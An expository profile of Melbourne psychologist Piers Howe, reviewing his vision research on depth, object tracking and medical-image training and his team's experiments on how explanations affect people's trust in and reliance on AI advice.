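# Piers Howe: from vision science to research on human trust in AI

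## Education, posts and collaborators

Piers Howe is a professor of psychology at the University of Melbourne. He trained as a vision scientist and spent the first part of his career studying how people see depth, judge the lightness of surfaces and track moving objects. Since 2017 he has also worked with computer scientists on how people use explanations and advice from AI systems. According to the university's *Information and Influence Lab* page, the laboratory he heads now works mainly on misinformation, meaning false information whether or not it is intended to deceive. Its other two themes are explainable AI and the wisdom of crowds, which is the study of how to get good answers by combining many people's judgments.

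### Trust, reliance and explanation

Trust in AI is a person's belief or attitude that an AI system will perform well at the job people rely on it to do. Reliance is acting on the system's output, with or without trusting it. For example, a driver lost in an unfamiliar city may distrust her navigation app because it sent her down a dead end last week, but still follow its directions because she has no map. She relies on the app without trusting it. Another driver may think the same app is excellent but never open it on his way home, because he knows the road.

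Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A lost driver would show this bias if she followed a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. Researchers can measure people's reliance on a system by counting how often they take its advice. To learn whether people trust the system, researchers have to ask them or find another way to learn what they believe.

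Explainable AI is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. A printout of every number inside a system that turns down loan applications would not help a rejected applicant understand the decision. On its project page *Explainable artificial intelligence*, the University of Melbourne therefore asks researchers to study not only the software's processes but also which questions people care about and what makes an explanation good for the person receiving it. Howe worked on these questions, which involve psychology as much as programming.

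### Oxford, Boston and Harvard

Howe has a master's degree from the University of Oxford and a PhD from Boston University. His University of Melbourne staff profile, *Prof Piers Howe*, lists both without subjects or dates. *Rate My Professor Piers Howe*, on AcademicJobs, where students rate their lecturers, lists a combined BA and MA in physics in 1998 and a doctorate in cognitive science in 2003. A rating site is a weak source for this, but its date for the doctorate agrees with *Piers DL Howe* on Neurotree, a user-edited family tree of neuroscientists, which places him in Stephen Grossberg's group at Boston University from 1999 to 2003.

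Grossberg builds mathematical models of brain circuits. Howe's thesis, on depth and lightness perception, combined such models with experiments on human observers. In 2003, he and Grossberg published a model of how layers of the visual cortex could turn the slightly different images in the two eyes into a three-dimensional scene. Howe's first listed paper, from 2001, is a single-author comment on three rival explanations of White's effect. In this illusion, grey bars that replace parts of the black stripes in a black and white pattern look lighter than identical grey bars that replace parts of the white stripes.

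He moved to Harvard Medical School in 2003 to work with Margaret Livingstone, a neurobiologist of vision, and the University of Melbourne records a Helen Hay Whitney fellowship, an American award for young biomedical researchers, under 2004. Their joint papers range from cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys to illusions of motion. One of them shows the sort of experimenter he was. People who look at a grid of grey lines on black see dark smudges where the lines cross, the Hermann grid illusion, and researchers often measured its strength by placing a white disk over a crossing and dimming it until it vanished. Howe and Livingstone (2007), in *The Use of the Cancellation Technique to Quantify the Hermann Grid Illusion*, distorted the grid so that the smudges disappeared altogether. With some of these distortions the brightness at which the disk vanished did not fall. Researchers using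 the technique had been measuring a different effect. (Studies of trust in AI run a similar hazard when the only thing they record is how often people follow the advice.)

Howe's second postdoctoral position was with Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe, who studied visual attention at Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. Neurotree gives no dates for the position, but his publications indicate roughly when he held it. His first paper with both men appeared in 2008, and a series of papers with Horowitz on multiple object tracking, a task in which people follow several moving targets among identical distractors, began in 2009. Howe also published a paper in this period with David Hubel, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the visual cortex. It was about the afterimages people see in dim light.

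### Melbourne

Howe has worked at the University of Melbourne since 2010. Before that he taught at the University of Massachusetts in Boston, Boston University and Harvard Medical School, according to the University of Melbourne's *Reviewer* page, a short biography from around 2019. At that time he was Director of Teaching and Learning for the School of Psychological Sciences and had taught classes of 25 to 800 students. He also ran studies on teaching, including a 2018 evaluation of a web-based learning aid in a second-year psychology subject.

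AcademicJobs is again the only source that dates his earlier ranks, listing him as a lecturer from 2010, a senior lecturer from 2012 and an associate professor in 2017. The University of Melbourne still called him an associate professor when it announced a podcast on misinformation on 25 October 2025, but his staff profile listed him as a professor by June 2026, so he was presumably promoted between those dates. Some pages still give his old rank, including the University of Melbourne biography titled *Associate Professor Piers Howe*.

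During the 2010s his interests expanded from vision to decision-making. He, his doctoral student Campbell Pryor and the psychologist Andrew Perfors studied why people conform to social norms, even plainly arbitrary ones, and published their results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. He also tested whether telling residents what their neighbours do gets them to prepare for wildfires, and wrote a report on gambling for the Victorian Government. This work concerned what makes people follow outside cues, so although it did not involve AI, it made his move from vision science to AI less abrupt than it looks from the dates alone.

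### The turn to AI

In 2017, Howe published *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* with Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg, two computer scientists at Melbourne. In this workshop paper at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, they urged people who build explainable AI to learn from the social and behavioural sciences. The other seven publications on the laboratory's list for that year deal with perception, attention or methods for studying them.

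The University of Melbourne lists two later contracts for Howe, one from 2018 for modelling "information and influence in human populations" and one from 2020 for a model to forecast and explain violent conflict within nation-states. Both subjects would interest a defence ministry, but the listing does not identify a client for either. AVERT, an Australian research network on violent extremism, states more generally in *Associate Professor Piers Howe* that the Department of Defence has commissioned work from him. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the department's research arm, also helped fund Miller's explainable AI project, on which the University of Melbourne lists Howe as a collaborator.

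The Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of university research outside medicine, also funded that project. Its *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2018) grant record shows that it approved the money in November 2018 for a project led by Miller, which began in January 2019 and ended in December 2022 after a one-year extension.

The laboratory's list has nine publications on AI between 2017 and 2025, two of them versions of the same study. Howe is the first author of one, a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with professional advice columnists. The other eight have different first authors, including Ronal Singh on three and Mor Vered on two. Since the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, it seems fair to think of Howe in explainable AI as the psychologist on a computing team, and to credit the experiments to the team.

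Howe continued his vision research during this time. In 2019, he and a group of radiologists compared a deep-learning system, a kind of AI that learns from many examples, with trained people at spotting hip fractures on X-rays. The study connects his work on vision and AI. He published a paper in 2022 on how people detect changes in what they see, and two in 2023 on teaching people to read ultrasound images.

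Misinformation is now the laboratory's main subject, but Howe began publishing on it later than on AI. The word first appears in one of his titles in 2023. The University of Melbourne now connects the two subjects by arguing that AI spreads a great deal of misinformation, that people increasingly use AI to fight it too, and that they can do so ethically only if humans can understand why the AI made its decisions. An undated author profile on The Conversation, *A/Prof Piers Howe*, lists him as director of the "Vision, Cognition and Behaviour Lab", which is probably the same laboratory under an earlier name.

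### Collaborators

After 2010, Howe's collaborators in vision research were mainly Australian rather than from Boston. He wrote most of his later tracking papers with Alex Holcombe of the University of Sydney and with his Melbourne colleagues Simon Cropper and Daniel Little. He has worked on medical images with the radiologist Frank Gaillard and two of Howe's doctoral students, first Weijia Chen and then Jessica Marris.

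The computing group formed around Miller and Sonenberg. Miller is best known for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a long survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation. In it he complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, when they could have started from how people explain things to each other. Vered and Singh worked on the project as staff, as did Eduardo Velloso and Frank Vetere, who study how people interact with computers. Paul Dourish of the University of California, Irvine, was an outside collaborator.

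Howe's regular co-authors on the psychology of information are Perfors, Nicolas Fay, Yoshihisa Kashima and Morgan Saletta. All four co-authored his 2024 study of a way to make people more discerning about what they share on social media. Perfors has worked with him most consistently, on papers about social norms, ultrasound training and misinformation. Perfors also directs the Complex Human Data Hub, a research group at the University of Melbourne, and the university's *Our People* page lists Howe as a member of the group. Howe's work on crowds is with the economist Tom Wilkening.

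Miller, Perfors and Kashima wrote a 2021 paper with Howe about explainable models for forecasting political instability. Its subject closely matches that of the 2020 contract.

Howe's newest collaborator is the philosopher Sam Baron, who leads a project on how to explain AI decisions using interventionism, the theory that to explain an outcome is to show how it changes when someone deliberately alters a cause. Howe and Sonenberg are his co-investigators on a 2025 collaboration with the University of Melbourne's data analysts, which the university describes in *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*. They are also his co-investigators on the larger project that the Australian Research Council now sponsors, which has a separate university page, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Howe's staff profile dates the council's grant to 2026.

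### The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

Three of Howe's colleagues have had roles at the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), which the University of Melbourne opened in March 2020 to bring together researchers in law, computing and other fields. Miller was its co-director, with the law professor Jeannie Paterson, and Sonenberg and Baron sit on its advisory board.

Howe does not appear in the centre's published lists. In June 2026 the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *People* page did not include him, though it listed Caitlin Hitchcock, a psychologist from his own school, as leader of a research theme. He is also not among the researchers and "CAIDE Community" members in the centre's *CAIDE End of Year Report* (2021), where the only Piers is Piers Gooding, a legal scholar. The centre's *CAIDE Capacities and Expertise*, an archived page from Miller's time as co-director, does not include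 him among its experts either. He may have gone to the centre's events or advised its staff informally, but the documents show only that he wrote papers and won grants with people who helped to run it, not that he was a member.

### Public roles

The bodies that list Howe deal with misinformation. He co-chairs the Information and Influence Hub, a national group of researchers from universities and Defence who meet monthly to hear talks and look for grants. Its 2026 programme includes Perfors in June and Saletta in August. He also co-chairs a Melbourne research initiative on harmful online communication, which brings together people from the sciences and humanities.

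Howe serves on the International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of experts that assesses the evidence on disinformation and advises governments. The panel's profile of him, *Dr. Piers Howe*, describes experiments that use a "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer system so that researchers can see how people respond to a tool before anyone has built it.

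His closest tie to government is with Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, for which he and Saletta wrote two reports, in 2024 and 2025, on how Australian society could withstand foreign disinformation. The University of Melbourne says this advice shaped national policy, but outsiders cannot yet judge how far that is true because the department has not released either report.

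## Research on vision: tracking moving objects and reading medical images

### Depth and lightness

People see depth partly because their two eyes look at the world from slightly different places. A pencil at arm's length seems to shift against the wall behind it when a viewer closes one eye and then the other, and the size of the shift depends on how far away the pencil is. To use this information, the brain has to work out which point in the left eye's image matches which point in the right eye's. Vision scientists call this the correspondence problem. It is hard for something like a picket fence, because the palings look alike and most of the possible pairings are wrong.

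In 2003, Howe and Stephen Grossberg published a computer simulation of how the brain might match the images from the two eyes. Simulated cells in the first visual area of the cortex pair up edges from the two eyes, and some of these pairings are false. Later stages suppress the false pairings and fill in surfaces between the remaining edges. Howe and Grossberg assigned the steps to particular layers of the cortex, so physiologists could in principle look for the cells. Howe's 2006 paper with Margaret Livingstone on macaque monkeys addressed a related problem. A cell that receives input from only a short stretch of a long straight edge cannot identify the matching stretch in the other eye, whereas a cell that responds to the ends of lines has a definite feature to match.

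In his work on lightness, Howe mostly tested other people's theories. Some of these explained White's effect, an illusion involving grey bars on black and white stripes, by the T-shaped junctions where the bars meet the stripes. In a 2005 paper listed on the University of Melbourne's *Vision, Cognition and Behaviour Lab* page, Howe reported that the illusion stayed just as strong after he removed the junctions, which means they cannot be its cause.

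### Following several objects at once

Tracking a moving object raises the correspondence problem again, this time between one moment and the next. The standard laboratory test is multiple object tracking, which the psychologists Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced in 1988. *Experimental Studies of the Attention Processing Model in Multiple Object Tracking Task* divides a trial into three stages. First, identical shapes, such as ten disks, appear on a screen, and a few flash to mark them as targets. The flashing then stops, and all the disks move randomly for several seconds. Finally, the disks stop, and the observer either picks out all the targets or says whether one particular disk was a target.

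The targets look exactly like the distractors during the movement, so the observer can identify a target only by following it. Holcombe (2023) explains in *Multiple Object Tracking* that experimenters usually make targets and distractors swap places from time to time. Otherwise an observer could do fairly well by remembering where the targets started.

Most people can follow about three to five moving targets at once. Hudson, Howe and Little (2012), in *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*, compare this task to watching cars and bicycles while waiting to cross a road. Howe also worked with Todd Horowitz and others on whether tests of this kind of attention could help doctors predict which older people will drive unsafely.

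People might track the targets by attending to all of them at once, which psychologists call parallel tracking. Or they might track them serially, attending to one after another and returning to each before it has moved too far. Pylyshyn and Storm argued for parallel tracking. Using what they considered cautious assumptions about how fast attention can move, they calculated that a serial tracker would score no more than about 40% on their displays. Their observers scored 87%. But if attention moves much faster than they assumed, a serial tracker could score well too.

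Howe, Cohen and colleagues (2010), in *Distinguishing between parallel and serial accounts of multiple object tracking*, used a test that did not require them to know the speed. They adapted the simultaneous-sequential method, which psychologists had used since the 1970s to find out whether people process several things together or in turn. In the simultaneous condition, all the objects moved and paused together. In the sequential condition, they took turns, with some moving while others stood still.

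Suppose there are four targets. In the simultaneous condition, all four move, then all pause, then all move again. In the sequential condition, only two might be moving at any moment. A paused target stays where it is, so someone who tracks targets one at a time can skip it and return to the moving ones sooner. The serial theory therefore predicts better scores in the sequential condition. If people track each target independently, how well they track one doesn't depend on whether the others are moving, so the scores should be equal.

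Howe and colleagues found that scores in the simultaneous condition were as good as or better than those in the sequential condition, for every number of targets they tried and wherever they placed the targets in the visual field.

The result counts heavily against a simple serial tracker, but is less of a problem for one that must keep visiting targets that have stopped. Such a tracker gains nothing from the pauses, so it should perform about equally well in both conditions. The result also poses a problem for one kind of parallel theory, in which the targets share a limited supply of attention. If people could shift attention from paused targets to moving ones, they should have done better in the sequential condition, as a simple serial tracker would.

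Some later evidence favours serial tracking. In *Splitting attention reduces temporal resolution from 7 Hz for tracking one object* (2013), Alex Holcombe and Wei-Ying Chen studied how quickly a distractor can move into the place a target has just left before people lose track of the target. People could cope with about seven of these replacements a second when tracking one target, but fewer than three when tracking three. A single focus of attention dividing its time among three targets would slow down by about that much, since a third of seven is a little over two. Parallel theories can explain the drop only with extra assumptions. This result is hard to reconcile with Howe's experiment, and neither settles the question alone.

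### Where things are and which is which

Whether attention works in series or in parallel, it needs some way of recording where the targets are. It could record each target's place on the retina, the light-sensitive surface at the back of the eye, or its place in the scene, for example "near the left edge of the screen". An eye movement changes a target's place on the retina but not its place in the scene.

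Howe, Yair Pinto and Horowitz tested this in 2010 with smooth pursuit, the steady eye movement people make when they watch a passing car. They concluded that people use both kinds of coordinates. But people tracking several objects also make saccades, the quick eye jumps people make when reading, which might change how the brain stores locations. In *Remapping attention in multiple object tracking* (2011), Howe, Drew and colleagues therefore had observers track three of six identical disks while looking at a cross that kept switching between two positions. The disks moved inside an invisible square. In some trials the square jumped with the cross, which kept the disks in roughly the same region of the retina but moved them in the scene. In others the square stayed still, so the disks stayed in the same region of the scene but jumped on the retina. Comparing the two kinds of trial shows which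 disruption harms tracking more.

When tracking objects, people may know where the objects are and what they are without knowing which object is in which place, according to the lab's research summary on the University of Melbourne's *Object Tracking* page. Howe and Adam Ferguson called this the identity-location binding problem in a 2015 paper. For example, a spectator at a football match may know that three strikers are in the penalty area, and know their names, but be unable to say which of them is at the near post.

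Pylyshyn had already reported part of this in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*. He gave each target an identifier, such as a number or a starting position, and people who had tracked the targets successfully were poor at recalling which was which. This puzzled him because following a target seems to require treating it as the same individual from one moment to the next. People tended to lose the identities when objects came close together, and they confused two targets more often than they confused a target with a distractor. An observer who swaps two targets still gets full marks on an ordinary tracking test, since both are targets.

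The brain may have separate mechanisms for tracking positions and identities, with the one for identities able to handle fewer objects. Or both tasks may draw on a common resource, in which case extra effort on identities should make people worse at tracking positions. Howe's 2011 paper with Michael Cohen, Pinto and Horowitz reports a trade-off between tracking identities ("what") and positions ("where"), which fits the common resource explanation better.

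### Why people lose track

By then, researchers seriously disagreed about whether such a resource exists. In 2010, psychologists at Northwestern University proposed that people can in principle track any number of objects and fail only because objects get too close together. At close range, attention to one target suppresses whatever is just around it, including other targets, and a distractor that passes very near a target can be mistaken for it.

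To explain under this theory why speed makes tracking harder, the Northwestern group proposed that fast objects have more near misses in the same amount of time. If so, doubling a display's speed and halving its duration should not make tracking harder, because the objects travel just as far and pass each other just as often.

They tested this with twelve circles in six pairs. The circles in each pair revolved around a central point, always on opposite sides of it, and reversed direction at random. One circle in each pair was a target, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. Observers were 92% accurate when the circles made one revolution in total and 61% accurate when they made nine. The main comparison was between two displays in which the circles made three revolutions, but in one display they moved three times as fast for a third of the time. Accuracy was 74.5% in one and 74.2% in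 the other.

A second experiment gave a similar result, but accuracy fell by about seven points at the highest speed. The Northwestern group attributed this to a speed limit that applies to each object separately. For instance, a very fast target travels a long way during a blink. They argued that such a limit should not depend on the number of targets, and they found a similar drop when people followed only two. They also cited an early report of Howe's simultaneous-sequential result as support, because people did as well when everything moved as when some objects stood still.

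A 2013 experiment from San José State University contradicted them, finding that higher speed made tracking worse even when the number of close encounters was the same at every speed. Speed impaired tracking more when people had more targets to follow. A shared resource explains this if fast targets use more of it, but a separate speed limit for each object does not.

In 2013 Howe, Chen and Holcombe confirmed that adding targets lowers performance on each one even when the targets do not interfere with each other. The spacing theory could still hold only if targets interfered at distances well beyond the range at which neighbouring objects normally blur together in side vision. Holcombe, Chen and Howe looked for this long-range interference in a 2014 study and did not find it. They concluded that people have a limited resource for tracking and must share it among the targets.

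The Northwestern group reasonably objected that saying people fail because they run out of a resource may only restate that they fail. Their own theory at least specified a mechanism and made predictions that could be shown to be false.

In a later experiment at the University of Washington, six observers each completed 1,920 trials, tracking one disk above the centre of the screen, one below it, or both. The disks were far enough apart to avoid ordinary crowding. Observers were right 72% of the time with one target and 52% with two, compared with 33% for guessing. When they tracked one target, removing the disks from the other half of the screen raised accuracy by only two points, so crowding could not account for the 20-point drop. Observers who got one target right were hardly more likely to get the other wrong. This is evidence against the idea that they could follow only one target and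 guessed the other, although that would have produced a drop of about the same size. The experimenters suggested that people may sample both targets at intervals and sometimes lose one completely between samples. Another possibility is that people switch between the targets too slowly to keep up.

Holcombe returned to the question in a short book in 2023. He thinks there is a bottleneck in how the brain selects and updates locations, and that each half of the visual field has its own limit. A person can therefore follow more targets when they are split between the left and right than when they are all on one side. He also warns that deliberate reasoning can distort results on tracking tasks, and says a full understanding is still far off. The evidence so far favors the resource theorists in the argument about spacing, since crowding alone cannot explain why tracking gets worse as targets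 are added, but they have not yet established what the resource is.

### Learning to read medical images

Howe's other long-running interest in vision is how people learn to see what experts see. A radiologist may recognise a fracture at a glance but have trouble explaining how. Perceptual training tries to teach this skill through many examples with immediate feedback, without anyone having to put the signs of a fracture into words. The learner decides whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, finds out at once whether that was right, and goes on to the next.

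In 2017 Howe, his doctoral student Weijia Chen, the radiologist Frank Gaillard and others tried this with hip fractures, some of which are easy to miss on an ordinary X-ray. The learners, who had no medical background, became considerably better at finding the fractures.

Two years later the same researchers and one new colleague used the X-rays to train a deep-learning system. The comparison was unusually direct because the software learned much as the people had, from labelled examples and its own mistakes. The best human learners needed less than an hour of training to perform about as well as the software. The researchers used the result to criticise the then-common claim that software which could detect one condition on one kind of image had matched a specialist. If a person with no medical knowledge can learn to do the same thing in an hour, the task tests only a small part of what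 a radiologist does. That seems right, though comparing the software with the best learners rather than typical ones favoured the humans.

Perceptual training works less well on harder images. In a 2023 study led by Howe's doctoral student Jessica Marris, people without medical training were trained to judge the amount of fat in a liver from an ultrasound scan. This is a matter of degree, unlike looking for a crack in a bone. The learners improved quickly at first and then more slowly, but did not reach the level of experts. Marris, Howe and their colleagues also tried several versions of the training, including one with notes on the images, and all worked about equally well.

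The 2019 comparison, which tested people against software on a single narrow task, is now dated. Researchers have since tested AI in working screening programmes, where it assists radiologists. Breast screening is the best example, and Howe had worked on that too. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one reader alone misses more cancers. Readers miss cancers partly because cancer is rare, and people tend to overlook what they seldom find. In 2016 Chen and Howe tested whether inserting extra images known to show cancer would keep readers alert. This method did not detect more cancers than having two readers.

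In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a later randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The trial measured radiologists and software working together, so its results depended partly on when the radiologists took the software's advice and when they overruled it.

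## How explanations affect people's use of AI decisions

Howe and his colleagues have tested, with mixed results, whether seeing the reasons for an AI's answer helps people who disagree with it work out who is wrong. A radiologist faces this problem when she disagrees with her software. Much of the work on explainable AI rests on the hope that explanations help in such cases.

### Who explanations are for

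The software designer Alan Cooper thought that programs were often hard to use because programmers made the design decisions and designed for themselves. He called this the inmates running the asylum. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers were making the same mistake with explanations. The experts who understood the models best, rather than the people who would receive the explanations, were deciding what counted as a good one.

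Miller, Howe and Sonenberg checked their view of the field against the reading list for the workshop where they presented the paper. Researchers in explainable AI had suggested the list's 23 articles. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg set aside one, a review of psychological research on explanation, and judged that 17 of the other 22 were about explainable AI. Eleven of the 17 cited no social science research on how people explain things. Four cited some, they credited one more with building on it, and the last cited an article they could not find. Only four of the 17 used data on human behaviour to evaluate their explanations. Ten did not, and the other three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate.

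The three authors called this survey "merely illustrative", which is fair, because it was small, they did the scoring themselves, and a single suitable citation was enough to earn a point. They had reserved the top score for using social science for articles with a new algorithm, but the only article on explainable AI that received it was a review. They also gave zero for social science to a paper they admired, even though it reported original experiments on how people judge explanations. The counts are reasonable evidence that the field neglected social science in 2017, but the survey did not measure trust, reliance or accuracy.

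The paper also summarised what social scientists had learned about explanations. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. For example, "because he was hot" is a poor answer to why Mr Jones opened the window if the person asking wants to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. People also prefer simple explanations, sometimes even to more probable ones. Miller and colleagues suggested that simpler explanations might therefore help to establish trust. But an explanation that is easy to accept could also lead people to accept a wrong answer.

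The Australian Research Council granted A$380,000 to Miller's project. The council expected the work to improve both understanding of AI decisions and trust in them.

### Letting people ask for information

People who supervise teams of robots can get advice from software, but often ignore it because they don't trust it. Explanations might help, though busy operators have little time to read them. In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) compared explanations that took people through the information in a fixed order with ones that let them ask for what they wanted.

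An early report of the work, in the workshop volume *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), describes an experiment with 36 students. They used unmanned vehicles to keep watch over sites on land and at sea in a simulated military operation. For each decision, the software proposed two plans, and the student chose the better one or rejected both. The students could see three kinds of information about the software's reasoning:

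- the facts it had used, such as the weather
- what it had inferred from them, such as whether a drone could fly
- what it predicted would happen, and how uncertain the predictions were

Students rated their trust in the software at 4.04 on average when they could choose what to look at and 3.66 when they had to follow the fixed order. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. They also responded about 15% faster when they could choose. Their performance scores were 55% with a choice and 51% with the fixed order, but that gap could easily be due to chance, as could the small difference in how usable they found the system. The workshop report nevertheless describes performance as improved and the system as much easier to use. In the journal article, Vered and colleagues wrote more cautiously that performance and usability held steady and at times improved.

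The clearest gain was therefore in trust, and accuracy did not clearly improve. More trust is welcome if operators had trusted the software too little, as the researchers assumed, but it would be a problem if the software was often wrong. The reported measures did not include reliance, so it is unclear whether the students who trusted the software more also followed its advice more often. Both conditions provided explanations, so the comparison cannot show whether either was better than no explanation. Other researchers, using a similar task with unmanned vehicles, found no evidence that letting people adjust how much information they saw improved their use of automation.

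### When the advice is wrong

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether explanations stop people from relying on bad advice. They used principles from cognitive psychology to design several kinds of explanation, then tried them on a simulated radiology task and a new version of Coloured Trails, a board game that AI researchers use to study decisions.

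The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes made it worse. But people finished faster with explanations and often made more accurate decisions. They found the work no harder or easier. How much they benefited depended heavily on context.

Another experiment, described in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, helps show how people can become more accurate while remaining at least as likely to follow bad advice. Physicians received diagnostic advice from AI with either a local explanation, which covers the case at hand, or a global one, which covers how the system reaches its decisions in general. When the advice was correct, physicians with local explanations got 92.8% of diagnoses right, compared with 85.3% for those with global explanations. When it was incorrect, they got 23.6% and 26.1% right, respectively.

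If the AI were right in eight cases out of ten, physicians with local explanations would get about 79% of all diagnoses right, and those with global explanations about 73%. Local explanations would give better results overall even though physicians who saw them were slightly worse at catching errors. One of the researchers said that physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly when they had local explanations, whether or not it was correct. The accuracy and timing figures, however, are evidence of reliance, not trust.

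Explanations may do more to prevent over-reliance when people can check them easily. *Explanations Reduce Overreliance* (2022) makes this case by comparing the effort of doing a task with the effort of checking the AI's explanation. If an AI answers a question about a passage and adds a long written justification, reading the justification may take as much work as reading the passage. Many people will read neither and accept the answer. On this account, earlier experiments found no benefit because they mostly used hard tasks with explanations that were also hard to check. The same reasoning might explain the results on automation bias in Howe's experiment, if those explanations took much effort to check.

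The form of an explanation also affects how much people rely on AI. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with help from AI. Written explanations made them rely on the AI too much. Adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, reduced this overreliance, perhaps because a practitioner can compare a highlighted area with the X-ray.

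A 2025 review of 35 studies found, as Howe's group had, that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias. It also found that they often failed to improve accuracy, whereas Howe's group had often seen gains. The reviewers thought it more promising to get people to check the AI's answers themselves. On this evidence, a hospital that adds explanations to its software can't rely on them to protect patients from the software's mistakes.

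### Explaining a refused loan

Unlike a radiologist using AI software, a loan applicant usually can't overrule the AI's decision. If the bank refuses him, he may want to know why, whether he has grounds to challenge the decision, and what he could do to get a loan next time. Banks and researchers often try to help with counterfactual explanations, which describe how an AI's decision would have differed if the input had been different.

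*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a customer called Evan. He earned $30,000 a year, had a poor credit rating and wanted to borrow $12,500 over five years. A model trained on real loan records rejected him. The researchers varied only his income and found that the model would have approved the loan if he had earned more than $42,000, which is the information a counterfactual explanation would give him.

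Software can find such explanations by searching for the smallest change to an applicant's details that reverses the decision. It therefore needs some way to compare a change in income with, say, a change in age. A common measure of the distance between the actual details x and the altered details x′ is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k indexes the details, and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much detail k typically varies between people. Dividing by it stops income from dominating just because incomes are in the thousands of dollars.

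The smallest change on this measure may not be the easiest for a person to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people preferred the explanation with the smallest change only 64% of the time. A model that accounted for individual preferences, developed after a further study with 41 people, predicted people's choices 84% of the time.

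Evan's counterfactual explanation gives him a target, a 40% pay rise, but no way to reach it. A directive explanation adds an action, which may be specific, such as paying off a car loan, or generic, such as reducing debt. Evan's directive explanations suggested ways to raise his income, such as changing jobs, finding a second job or getting a promotion.

Singh and colleagues proposed that software could find these actions by planning how to get from the applicant's present situation to one in which the model would approve the loan. Each action would have a cost and some probability of success, because someone who asks for a promotion may not get it. The software would look for the course of action with the best expected result. The researchers built a simple version to generate examples, but wrote the explanations for their experiment by hand.

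In that experiment, 54 people played loan officers and ranked three explanations for each of 15 customers. They ranked the specific directive first 49% of the time, the generic one 26% and the plain counterfactual 25%. The researchers had padded the counterfactuals to about the same length as the others so that people would not choose by length. The version published in 2023 reports a quantitative and a qualitative study, and adds a second setting in which AI predicts whether employees will resign. People again preferred both kinds of directive to plain counterfactuals.

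Evan's case was one of the exceptions, in which people were unusually likely to prefer the plain counterfactual. Many found the directives condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. The researchers noted that the advice resembled that on financial advice websites. People may not mind looking it up but dislike getting it from the bank that has just turned them down. All of these results concern preferences, mostly those of people imagining that they worked for the bank. They do not show whether applicants would trust the model more, follow the advice or get their loans.

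### Measuring whether people can act

Researchers often called their explanations "actionable" on the strength of their own intuition, which was the habit that Howe and his co-authors had criticised in 2017. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, defined an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. Their tool, which appeared in its final form in 2025, is a questionnaire. They began with 22 questions based on existing measures, including one for judging leaflets for patients, and reduced them to seven statements for people to rate. The information:

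1. is clear and easy to understand
2. helps the person understand the reasons for the decision
3. is relevant to the person's circumstances
4. is socially appropriate
5. lets the person find and correct misunderstandings about their situation
6. lets the person identify at least one feasible action
7. lets the person break any action into steps

The fourth statement covers the complaint about condescension.

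To validate the questionnaire, Singh and colleagues recruited 165 people online and showed them explanations of decisions about loans and about employees who might resign. The explanations were directives, counterfactuals or prototypes (typical cases with a given outcome). One group of 82 people saw explanations in pairs and chose the more actionable one, while the other 83 people rated explanations with the questionnaire. The researchers expected directives to rank highest and prototypes lowest. People did find directives the most actionable, and the questionnaire ratings matched the direct choices. The ratings also depended on people's role in the scenario, so the researchers suggested adapting the questionnaire to particular settings.

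This is good evidence that the questionnaire captures what people mean by "actionable", but weaker evidence that explanations with high scores help anyone, because the scenarios were hypothetical and nobody had to act. The questionnaire measures perceived actionability, not trust, reliance or accuracy. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) catalogues the kinds of information that explanations contain and the actions that users might take. Developers can use this catalogue to say in advance what they expect people to do with an explanation, and then check whether people do it.

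### Finding all the causes

A directive explanation is based on a counterfactual one, so if the counterfactual leaves out something important, the directive probably will too. Suppose Evan's bank also gave the model his postcode, and changing the postcode alone would have got the loan approved. If the bank's measure of distance treats a new postcode as a bigger change than a $12,000 pay rise, the software will report only his income. The directive will then be to look for a better job. If postcodes closely track race where he lives, he might have done better to challenge the decision.

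Baron (2023) makes this objection in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* with the example of a loan applicant, Alex, whose bank deliberately chooses a distance measure that hides the effect of race. Even without bad intent, a search for the smallest change can still miss a cause that requires a larger one. Such cases are a real concern because, according to the University of Melbourne, AI systems in the United States have systematically denied mortgages to Black applicants.

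Baron's alternative comes from interventionism. On this theory, one thing is a direct cause of another if some possible change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. To explain why it refused Evan the loan, the bank would change each input in turn, trying every possible value, and record which inputs could reverse the decision. It would then do the same with groups of inputs, because two changes together may reverse a decision that neither would reverse alone. Evan might learn that his income, his postcode and the size of the loan were each a cause, that his credit rating and length of employment together formed another, and that there were no others.

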